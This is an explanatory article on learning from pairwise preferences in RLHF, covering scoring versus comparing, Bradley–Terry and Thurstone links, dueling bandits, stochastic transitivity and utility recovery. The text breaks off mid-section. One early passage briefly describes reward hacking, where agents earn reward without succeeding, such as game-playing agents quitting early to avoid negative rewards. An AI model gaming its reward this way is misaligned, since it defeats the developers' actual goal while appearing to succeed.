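# Can Pairwise Preferences Replace Reward Signals? Stochastic Transitivity and What Happens When It Fails

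## What would it mean for comparisons to replace rewards?

Preference-based learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from judgements of the form "A is better than B". It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. For many tasks nobody knows how to define that number, but almost anyone can pick the better of two results. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. How far such choices can replace rewards depends on how consistently people choose and on what the learner needs to find out.

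### Two kinds of feedback

Suppose a cyclist has moved to a new city and wants a good route to work. A stopwatch gives each route a time, such as 22 minutes for the canal path. That time is a reward, because the cyclist can observe it for one route without comparing it to another. No instrument measures how pleasant a route is. A cyclist who knows both routes can still say that the canal path is nicer than the high street, and will probably say so again next week. But if asked to rate the canal path out of 100, the same cyclist might answer 70 on a grey day and 85 on a sunny one.

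Chatbots pose the same problem. To show what preference data look like, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use a student's question about a late assignment. The preferred answer is a polite draft email to the professor, and the rejected one begins "Just say you were busy". Real candidates are usually closer than that. Suppose the prompt is "How do I ask my professor for more time?" and the chatbot produces three answers:

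- Answer A is a courteous two-line email, ready to send.
- Answer B is a full-length email with an apology, a reason and a proposed new date.
- Answer C explains what such an email should contain and leaves the writing to the student.

No instrument measures how good these are, but people can read two and choose one. Suppose they choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time, perhaps because B covers everything in C and also supplies the draft.

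A choice of A over B carries ordinal information, meaning that it shows which option is better but not by how much. Cardinal information shows both. The cyclist's times are cardinal, since a 31-minute route is nine minutes worse than a 22-minute one. As Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) observe in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, anyone who holds the rewards can reconstruct the comparisons. But a single choice of A over B doesn't reveal the rewards, because it fits a tiny gap in quality as well as an enormous one. Frequencies such as 55% and 95% show the size of the gap only if one assumes that each option has a utility, a hidden number that explains the choices, and that gaps in utility translate into frequencies in a regular way.

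### Why collect comparisons at all?

One reason to replace rewards with comparisons is that hand-written rewards go wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward function would suit a household robot, or a car in busy city traffic. Designers who cannot measure success directly tend to reward something that usually accompanies it, and the learner may then find a way to earn the reward without succeeding. The survey's examples of this "reward hacking" include game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards. Early attempts to involve people in training had them assign the rewards themselves. In 2011 two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative judgements such as pairwise preferences, and modern RLHF descends from that work.

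People could give scores instead. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person to one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The other presented the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, so they could count errors the same way in both versions.

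| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
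| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, though only slightly more accurate for taglines. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement between participants. Comparing may be faster partly because one choice covers two questions.

The accuracy result is odd at first sight. Scores contain comparisons, so a list of scores ought to be at least as informative as the comparisons one can extract from it. That argument would hold if people compared by silently scoring both items and checking which number was larger. Shah and colleagues conclude that they do not. A later analysis, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), pooled six Mechanical Turk experiments and tested whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores followed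 the same distribution. The evidence of a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks, which are the ones where developers most want human judgement. (The strength of such evidence also depends on the number of responses, which varied between experiments, so this is a hint about the size of the effect and no more.)

Scores are also hard to calibrate. One person's 70 is another's 85, some raters are generous throughout, and the same rater's scores drift over an afternoon. A comparison cancels out anything that shifts both scores equally, but it yields only one bit, whereas a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. When Shah and colleagues estimated the underlying quantities from their data, comparisons gave better estimates only in tasks where their noise was low enough to make up for the lost information.

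People can still say how strongly they prefer one answer to another, even though scoring is difficult. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) showed people two chatbot answers and asked how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. They gathered more than 25,000 judgements, and participants reported anecdotally that naming a sum took about 6–10% longer per item than a plain choice. That is far less than the extra time in the Mechanical Turk tasks, probably because participants were still comparing two answers side by side and only had to judge the size of the gap. Developers collect plain choices partly for convenience, but this may save less time than they assume.

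### From choices to a training signal

RLHF converts the choices back into numbers. The developer starts with prompts, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer, and uses them to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Fitting adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The name "reward model" is slightly misleading, because the model outputs a utility estimated from comparisons rather than a reward that anyone observed.

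Developers in 2026 mostly prefer to use a program as the source of reward when one can check the answer. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from RLHF towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and attributes it to reward hacking and to subjects like mathematics where correctness is unambiguous. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a checker returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. The guide also concedes that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, and the email to the professor falls in that category.

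Many developers therefore combine several sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following. For tasks without a checkable result, a second model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and its confidence is converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate that serves as the reward. Other developers write rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one and combines into a score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the chatbot itself as a judge, with only a small set of human annotations. People now make fewer of the judgements directly, but some tasks still require judgement.

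Some recent methods keep only the order of the scores and discard their sizes. Suppose a reward model scores the three emails 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which gives about 0.59, 0.57 and −1.15. These numbers determine how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards or away from each answer. Group Ordinal Policy Optimisation (GOPO) instead ranks the answers and spaces them evenly between 2 and −2, so the emails get 2, 0 and −2, even though A and B nearly tied. According to Pronesti and colleagues, GOPO did better than GRPO on tasks that depend on subjective judgement. In their own tests on a checkable task, spotting flaws in clinical trials, GOPO with a learned judge reached 54.7% accuracy, while GRPO with a correctness check reached 57.7%. The two methods received different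 signals in those tests, so the gap can't be attributed to ranking alone. A hybrid that sorts answers by correctness and uses the judge's ranking only to separate answers of equal correctness reached 59.5%.

### Bandits and duels

Theorists study these questions in a simple setting called the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of a fixed set of options, or "arms", and observes a noisy reward. It has to divide its rounds between options that have done well so far and options it knows little about. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much less total reward the learner gets than if it had always picked the best option. A cyclist who tries the 31-minute route once before settling on the 22-minute one has a regret of nine minutes.

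In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) surveys this setting. A table of the probabilities q(i, j) that option i beats option j, with q(i, j) + q(j, i) = 1, describes it completely. RLHF is close to a dueling bandit in which the prompt changes each round, if we treat a whole answer as a single action.

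Regret needs a new definition here, since the learner never observes a reward to fall short of. If i* is the best option, the common choice is to charge each round

regret = ½ [q(i*, i) − ½] + ½ [q(i*, j) − ½],

which is the average margin by which the best option would beat the two that the learner picked. Take A as the best email. A duel between B and C costs half of 0.05 plus half of 0.10, or 0.075. A duel between A and C costs 0.05, and a learner that has made up its mind can pit A against itself for nothing. The unit of this regret is probability of winning. A regret of 0.05 leaves open whether the student who received C missed a slightly smoother email or failed the course.

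The definition also assumes that there is a best option, which can be decided in more than one way. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's Borda score is its average probability of beating the other options. Among the emails, A is the Condorcet winner, with 55% against B and 60% against C. Yet B has the highest Borda score, 0.70 against 0.575 for A, because it beats C so often. This disagreement can't arise with rewards, since the best option is by definition the one with the highest average reward. And if preferences run in a cycle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, there is no Condorcet winner.

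### Three demands on a replacement

Whether comparisons can replace rewards depends on which of the jobs that rewards do one has in mind.

The most modest is **finding the best option in one situation**. A chatbot that must show the student one email only needs to identify the best one. Ordinal information is the right kind for this, and with enough comparisons a learner can estimate every entry in the table of probabilities to any desired accuracy. But the table may not single out a best option, or different definitions of "best" may pick different options, as they do for A and B.

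It is harder to recover **how much better one option is than another**. Suppose email A has the highest utility, followed by B and then C, and a developer must choose between two versions of the chatbot. One always produces B. The other produces A half the time and C half the time. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine which version is better. The second is better if the step from B up to A is larger than the step from C up to B, that is, if u_A − u_B > u_B − u_C, and worse if it is smaller. The size of the difference also matters when a better email takes more resources to produce, for instance when A takes twice as much computing as B and someone has to judge whether the improvement is worth it.

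Hardest of all is **supporting trade-offs across situations**. A chatbot answers millions of different prompts with one set of parameters, and a change that improves some answers can spoil others. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models and three prompts. One model is a little better on two of the prompts, and the other avoids a critical medical error on the third. Counting wins favours the first model by two to one, though almost anyone would rather have the second. To get such cases right a developer would want to maximise something like

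V = Σ p(x) · u(x, y),

where the sum runs over prompts x, p(x) is how often each prompt occurs, and u(x, y) is the utility of the answer y that the model gives. It is not enough to know the sizes of the gaps within each prompt. The gaps for the medical prompt and for the email prompt must also be in the same unit. If the model could give its best answer to every prompt at once, the problem would vanish, and finding the best option in each situation would be all that anyone needed.

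Rewards do not meet this last demand automatically either. A checker that gives one point for every correct answer treats a trivial sum and a drug dosage alike. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* makes the general point that being able to verify an outcome does not settle what to reward, or by how much. But the developer can see the checker's scale and change it, for example by giving ten points for the dosage and one for the sum. A developer who has only a record of which answers people preferred has no scale to adjust, and must either infer one from those choices or ask people for more than a choice.

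## What do linear stochastic transitivity models assume?

Linear stochastic transitivity (LST) models assume that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. This assumption lets a developer infer a scale from a record of choices alone. "Stochastic" means that choices are partly random, "transitivity" means that the utilities put all the options in a single order, and "linear" means that the options sit along a line at definite distances from one another. The Bradley–Terry model is one example.

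### Utilities and a link function

In an LST model, the probability that option i beats option j is

q(i, j) = F(u_i − u_j),

where u_i and u_j are the two utilities and F is the link function, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. F is increasing, so a wider gap makes the result more predictable. It also satisfies F(x) + F(−x) = 1, because one of the two options has to win. It follows that F(0) = ½, so options of equal utility split evenly.

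In a linear stochastic transitivity (LST) model, the probability that one option beats another depends only on the gap between their utilities. If emails A and B have utilities 3 and 2, A beats B exactly as often as it would with utilities 103 and 102. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but an LST model with a fixed link computes all 4,950 from only 99 numbers, the gaps between neighbouring options.

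### Where the randomness comes from

People who think A is better still pick B sometimes. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, describe a simple process that would produce this behaviour and lead to the LST formula. On each occasion the person perceives the utilities with some noise, as v_i = u_i + ε_i and v_j = u_j + ε_j, and picks the larger. Option i therefore wins when

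ε_j − ε_i < u_i − u_j.

This happens with probability F(u_i − u_j), where F(x) is the probability that ε_j − ε_i is below x. If the two noise terms are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, swapping them doesn't change the distribution of their difference, so F has the symmetry that the definition requires.

The choice of noise determines the link. Start with Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let a = e^(u_i) and b = e^(u_j). The density of v_i at x is then a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x)), and the probability that v_j is below x is exp(−b·e^(−x)). Multiplying the two and integrating over x gives

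q(i, j) = ∫ a·e^(−x)·exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)) dx = a / (a + b).

Substituting t = e^(−x) reduces the integral to that of a·e^(−(a+b)t) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a+b). Dividing the numerator and denominator by a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j))). This is the logistic function of u_i − u_j, which is the Bradley–Terry link.

Independent standard Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. The difference between two such noise variables is Gaussian with variance 2, so q(i, j) = Φ((u_i − u_j)/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function.

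With exponential noise of rate λ, a noise term exceeds x with probability e^(−λx). If i is ahead of j by Δ ≥ 0, then j wins only if ε_j exceeds ε_i by more than Δ. With no gap, j would win with probability ½, and the gap multiplies that probability by e^(−λΔ). Hence q(i, j) = 1 − ½e^(−λΔ), which is the Laplace link.

A single pair can't distinguish these links, since each can produce any probability strictly between 0 and 1. They differ in how they combine comparisons. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply. Each of these odds is 7 to 3, so A's odds against C are 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58 or about 0.845. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, differences on the standard Gaussian scale add. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a difference of about 0.524, so the difference between A and C is about 1.049, and A beats C with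 probability Φ(1.049), or about 0.853.

| Noise | Link, for a gap Δ ≥ 0 | A beats C after two steps of 0.7 | Underdog's chance after five steps of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) | 0.845 | 1.4% |
| Gaussian | Φ(Δ/√2) | 0.853 | 0.4% |
| Exponential | 1 − ½e^(−λΔ) | 0.820 | 3.9% |

Telling 0.845 from 0.853 would take roughly 8,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the two 0.7s were known exactly. This fits the finding in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) that fitted Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models are usually very similar. The two link functions differ much more for lopsided contests. After five steps, the underdog wins more than three times as often under Bradley–Terry as under Thurstone–Mosteller.

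### From handwriting to chess

The noisy-utility idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), L. L. Thurstone considered an observer judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. Each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the "discriminal process", leaving open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone assumed the variation was Gaussian.

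The logistic version appeared a year later in work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Hamilton and colleagues collect many later justifications. One, from 1967, treats a sensation as the combined effect of many small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the noise is Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model, whereas if it responds to the largest, the noise in the limit follows an extreme-value distribution such as the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. People choosing between two emails can't tell which process produced their choice. Most users of Bradley–Terry choose it because the logistic function is convenient.

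Thurstone also saw how much depends on the noise being equally large for every option. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, gives an example with three specimens. Observers agree closely about specimen A, less about B and least about C, with the spread of their judgments growing by half at each step. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Assuming equal noise would lead to the false conclusion that the gaps are equal. This mistake would be hard to notice, because the equal-noise model predicts that C beats A about 87% of the time, and the true figure is about 85%.

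### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

An LST model restricts the probabilities even when the link is unknown. Take three options such that i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time. Three conditions place increasingly high floors under q(i, k):

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires q(i, k) ≥ ½.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires q(i, k) ≥ min(q(i, j), q(j, k)).
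- Strong stochastic transitivity requires q(i, k) ≥ max(q(i, j), q(j, k)).

Every LST model satisfies the strong condition. Suppose q(i, j) ≥ ½ and q(j, k) ≥ ½. Since F is increasing and F(0) = ½, it follows that u_i ≥ u_j and u_j ≥ u_k. The gap from i to k is the sum of the gaps from i to j and from j to k, and neither of these is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. Applying F to all three gaps gives q(i, k) ≥ q(i, j) and q(i, k) ≥ q(j, k). Strong transitivity implies moderate because a maximum is never below a minimum, and moderate implies weak because q(i, j) and q(j, k) are both at least ½.

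The preferences among the three emails to the professor show that the reverse implications don't hold. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 95%, and A beats C 60%. The last figure is above 55%, so the preferences satisfy moderate transitivity, but strong transitivity would require at least 95%. No LST model can therefore reproduce them, whatever its link function. Bradley–Terry, for example, would need A to beat C 96% of the time. If A beat C only 52% of the time, moderate transitivity would fail too, but weak transitivity would still hold. At 45%, the preferences would form a cycle and violate weak transitivity as well.

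Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, prove that strong transitivity holds if and only if any option i that beats j at least half the time also does at least as well as j against every third option. Under LST, therefore, a Condorcet winner always has the top Borda score. The Condorcet winner among the emails does not, which is another sign that LST fails there.

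Strong transitivity depends on the noise being independent across options. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that can be read as a panel of five people, each with a consistent ranking. Two rank the options 1, 2, 3, two rank them 2, 3, 1, and one ranks them 3, 1, 2. If a panellist is picked at random for each comparison, option 1 beats 2 with probability 3/5, 2 beats 3 with probability 4/5, and 3 beats 1 with probability 3/5, so even weak transitivity fails. Each panellist has utilities, but the differences between panellists do not act like independent noise on each option.

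### A table that no link function fits

With only three options, strong transitivity is essentially all that LST requires. Davidson and Marschak point out that one can then always find suitable utilities, as long as the link is free to take whatever shape the data need. (Exact ties may call for a link with flat stretches.) The difference between strong transitivity and LST appears at four options. Consider this table, in which each entry is the probability that the row option beats the column option:

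| | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Option 2 | | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Option 3 | | | 0.80 |

The table is strongly transitive because the probabilities never fall along a row, as the opponents get worse, and never rise down a column, as the contenders get worse. We now suppose that some utilities and some link F produced the table.

1. Since q(1, 2) = 0.6 is less than q(3, 4) = 0.8, the gap u_1 − u_2 must be smaller than the gap u_3 − u_4.
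2. Adding u_2 − u_3 to both sides shows that u_1 − u_3 must be smaller than u_2 − u_4.
3. So q(1, 3) can be at most q(2, 4). But q(1, 3) is 0.9 and q(2, 4) is 0.8.

The argument requires only that F never decreases, so changing the link cannot make the model fit these probabilities. The tie between q(2, 4) and q(3, 4) isn't needed either, because the contradiction remains if q(2, 4) is changed to 0.82.

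People could easily produce such a table by considering more than one quality. Shah and colleagues imagine four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and whose comfort follows the same order. If one car is at least 10 kilometres per litre better, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. Because the first probability is higher, LST requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 2 beats car 4 every time, on fuel alone, while car 1 beats car 3 only 7/8 of the time, on comfort. This is a reasonable way to choose a car, but it depends on two numbers per car, and LST allows only one.

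Giving each option only one number limits how well LST models can fit some strongly transitive tables. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any number of options from four upwards, some of these tables stay at least a fixed distance from every LST table, measured by the average squared error across the whole table. This holds even if the modeller chooses the link after seeing the true probabilities. Collecting more data or adding more options therefore doesn't eliminate the error. The guaranteed error is small, though, as their proof implies a root-mean-square error of at least about two percentage points per entry. That would hardly matter to someone who only wants to know which option is better, but it could matter to someone who infers utilities from the probabilities.

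In the worst case, LST makes the table only slightly easier to estimate than strong transitivity does. Shah and colleagues show that, with one comparison per pair of n options, the best possible average squared error under strong transitivity shrinks roughly as 1/n, almost the same rate as under Bradley–Terry or Thurstone–Mosteller. The method that achieves this searches over possible orderings and is too slow for large n, and the faster general method they analyse has a worse guarantee. Under moderate or weak transitivity alone, however, the worst-case error never falls below a constant, because so many entries can vary freely that comparisons of one pair may provide almost no information about another.

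Some experiments suggest that people's choices satisfy strong transitivity but violate LST. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which rejected all the link functions it tried but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models* (2022) reports a laboratory test with repeated choices between risky prospects. The results refuted the hypothesis that utility differences determine choice probabilities, but supported a looser model in which the probability is some other regular function of the two utilities.

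### Debreu's conditions

In 1958 the economist Gerard Debreu asked what would guarantee that utility differences determine choice probabilities. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) states Debreu's answer as two conditions.

Under the quadruple condition, for any four options a, b, c and d, q(a, b) ≥ q(c, d) exactly when q(a, c) ≥ q(b, d). LST implies the condition if the link is strictly increasing, because u_a − u_b ≥ u_c − u_d rearranges to u_a − u_c ≥ u_b − u_d. The four-option table above violates the condition.

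Solvability means that the set of options has no gaps. If a beats b with probability at least π and c with probability at most π, then a beats some option e with probability exactly π. Together, the two conditions guarantee that there are utilities whose differences are in the same order as the probabilities. A strictly increasing link function can then convert those differences into the probabilities.

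A fixed list of emails can't normally meet the solvability condition. A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, but solvability also requires an email that A beats exactly 57% of the time, and the list has none. Lotteries can meet the condition because their odds can be varied continuously, and Ryan's results concern choices of that kind. But a list can satisfy LST without meeting the solvability condition. For a short list, Davidson and Marschak describe a direct test, which involves sorting the probabilities by size, writing down the inequalities between utility gaps that this order implies, and checking whether any set of utilities satisfies them all. Checking the quadruple condition alone isn't enough, because a finite table of probabilities can satisfy it even when no utilities fit.

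Choices that people always make the same way cause a different problem. Davidson and Marschak note that people always prefer 6 cents to 5 cents, and thousands of dollars to nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so a strict reading would make the two gaps in utility equal, which is absurd. They therefore restrict the theory to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes many ordinary comparisons. People rarely choose an option that is transparently worse in every respect, even when it is only slightly worse, and Ryan calls this a major limitation of utility-difference models. Email B may likewise beat C so often because the comparison is easy, not because the gap is enormous.

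### Adding features of the situation

So far each option has had a utility of its own, which a learner must infer from comparisons involving that option. This is no use to a chatbot that meets new prompts and writes new answers all day. Contextual LST instead computes the utility from observed features:

u_i = θ·x_i = θ_1 x_i1 + θ_2 x_i2 + … + θ_d x_id,

where x_i is a list of d numbers describing option i and the situation, and θ is a list of weights. The probability that i beats j becomes F(θ·(x_i − x_j)). Once the learner has estimated θ, it can predict the result for two answers that nobody has ever compared.

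Suppose an email has two features: its length in hundreds of words, and a second number that equals this length if the student is reading on a phone and zero otherwise. Let the weights be 0.5 and −1. Email A has 30 words and email B has 150. At a desk, B's utility is higher by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so under Bradley–Terry B wins about 65% of the time. On a phone, each extra hundred words lowers utility by 0.5, so A's utility is higher by 0.6 and A wins about 65% of the time, even though the weights are the same.

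A feature that is the same for both answers, such as "the student is on a phone", cancels out of x_i − x_j and can't affect the choice, so comparisons within a situation contain no information about that feature's weight. The situation can affect the choice only through a feature that combines it with a property of the answer, such as "length on a phone".

"Linear" refers to two separate assumptions. LST assumes that the probability of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their utilities. Contextual LST also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. Either assumption can fail without the other. If students like medium-length emails best, no single weight on length can represent that preference, but adding the square of the length as a feature fixes the problem. Chatbot developers usually let a neural network compute the utility instead of using a weighted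 sum of hand-chosen features, but they still assume that the probability depends on the difference in utility.

A failure of the difference assumption is harder to repair. An LST model gives each answer to a prompt a number and compares answers by the difference, so its preferences among those answers must satisfy strong transitivity, however elaborate the formula for utility. Adding detail about the three emails therefore cannot make an LST model fit 55%, 95% and 60%. Fitting them requires changing how the model compares answers. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proposes a model in which the probability depends on how differentiated the two options are as well as on their utilities.

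### The premises, one by one

Bengs and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the link in advance and only has to learn the weights. Their learning algorithm, CoLSTIM, uses the known link to imitate the noise. LST could hold without the noise assumption, which is one way to justify the difference assumption. The following list combines these assumptions with those already introduced.

| Premise | What it requires | How it could fail |
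|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The judge always picks one of the two options | The judge calls a tie or rejects both |
| Stable choices | A pair has the same probability on every occasion, and earlier choices don't affect later ones | The judge gets tired, or remembers the last answer |
| No presentation effects | Swapping the positions of the options changes nothing | Judges favour whichever answer they read first |
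| One utility per option | An option's utility is the same against every rival | A short email looks better next to a rambling one |
| Difference only | The probability depends on u_i − u_j and nothing else | Buyers weigh fuel and comfort by different rules |
| Equal, independent noise | Every option's noise is a separate draw from one distribution | Observers agree about one specimen and not another |
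| Known link | The modeller has chosen the right F | The true noise produces more upsets than the logistic link allows |
| No certain choices | Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 | One option is plainly worse in every respect |
| Common utilities | All judges share the same utilities | A panel contains several different rankings |
| Linear features | Utility is a weighted sum of features that the learner observes | Medium length is best, or nobody recorded the tone |
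| Common weights and noise | θ and F are the same in every situation | People judge medical answers less reliably than emails |

Some of these assumptions are easy to check. A developer can show the same two answers in both orders, or ask the same question twice. Whether forced choice holds depends partly on how one runs the experiment. Davidson and Marschak discuss whether a subject who refuses to choose should count against the theory or be dropped, but they report that no subject in their experiment refused.

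Unequal noise across situations is much harder to detect. If people judge medical answers with twice as much noise as emails, their choices between medical answers will split more evenly, and a model that assumes equal noise will estimate the utility gaps between those answers at half their true size. People would choose at exactly the same rates if the noise were equal and the gaps really were half as large.

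## If the model holds, how much of the reward can be recovered?

If choices follow an LST model with a known link, a learner with enough comparisons can work out the gap in utility between any two options. It can't work out the utilities themselves, because adding the same constant to all of them wouldn't affect people's choices. The learner can recover the gaps only because people choose inconsistently. If someone picks the better of two emails 73% of the time, the learner can tell roughly how much better it is, which it couldn't do if they picked that email every time.

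Perfect judges are therefore less informative than slightly erratic ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that after infinitely many comparisons, choices with Bradley–Terry noise leave fewer possible utilities than noiseless choices do. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

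### From a win rate to a gap in utility

To recover a gap Δ from a win rate q, the learner runs the link backwards. For the logistic link this gives

Δ = ln(q / (1 − q)).

If one draft email beats another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap in utility between them is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. A gap of one unit therefore corresponds to a win rate of about 73%.

The win rate observed in a hundred comparisons only approximates the true win rate q. With n comparisons, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing this by the slope of the link, which is q(1 − q) for the logistic function, gives the standard error of the reward gap, 1/√(n·q(1 − q)).

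| Wins in 100 | Estimated gap | Standard error | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 | about 80 |
| 73 | 0.99 | 0.23 | about 100 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 0.33 | about 220 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | about 2,000 |

Large utility gaps are hard to measure because the link is almost flat there, so a tiny change in the win rate corresponds to a large change in the gap. After 99 wins in 100 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 94.6% to 99.97%, which corresponds to a gap between 2.9 and 8.3. An option whose true win rate is 99% also has a 37% chance of winning all 100 comparisons, in which case the estimated gap is infinite. For even larger gaps, each extra unit of utility multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7.

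Comparing both options with a third one halfway between them reduces the standard error of the estimated 4.6-unit gap from 1.0 to about 0.7, with fifty comparisons for each half. This works only if gaps add up exactly as the link function implies.

### The missing zero

A learner that only has to pick an option can ignore the unknown constant and set one utility to zero, because the constant shifts every option's utility equally. It also shifts the average utility of every lottery over those options equally, so the learner can still compare a sure thing with a gamble.

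But comparisons alone can't show that all the options are bad. A student who must choose among three rude emails will pick the least rude, and the record of choices may look just like one for three excellent emails. Adding "send nothing" as a fourth option would let the learner infer which emails are better than sending nothing.

Another remedy is to ask about one option at a time. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a learner that must keep harmlessness above a threshold. Differences between options can't establish whether it does, so a person also says yes or no to whether a single piece of behaviour is harmless. The probability of a "yes" depends on how far its harmlessness is above the threshold.

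The unit of utility is also lost if the learner has to estimate how noisy the judgements are, because doubling every utility and all the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves both problems with two anchors, which are fixed levels of utility. For individual answers, the learner receives information about how likely the answer is to exceed each level. The anchors supply a zero, and the known distance between them supplies a unit.

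If two groups of options are never compared with each other, even through a chain of intermediate options, each group has its own constant, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves for answers to a prompt. In RLHF, people normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has a separate constant. This doesn't affect the choice of answer, since a chatbot never has to choose between answers to different prompts. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to a fixed list of options has a stricter requirement. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the set of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any option to any other. An option that has never lost breaks this condition, and its estimated utility goes to infinity.

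Adding a constant can change the best plan when the learner assigns a utility to each step of a task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider people who compare short clips of behaviour, all of the same length. Adding a constant to every step raises both clips' totals equally, so it changes no choice. But whole attempts at the task can differ in length. Suppose the true utility is −1 per step until the learner reaches a goal, so the best plan is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes it +1, and the best plan is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments, and they suspect it partly explains why researchers so often force every attempt to have the same length.

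In principle, comparing clips of different lengths solves the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry choices determine the utility of every possible step if people compare all possible clips, including an empty clip with no steps. The empty clip's total utility is zero, which provides the missing reference point. But it is hard to imagine how to ask a person to compare a clip with an empty one.

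### Why the learner needs noise and a known link

Wang and colleagues prove two impossibility results about a learner that must choose between a sure, middling outcome and a gamble that leads to either the best outcome or the worst.

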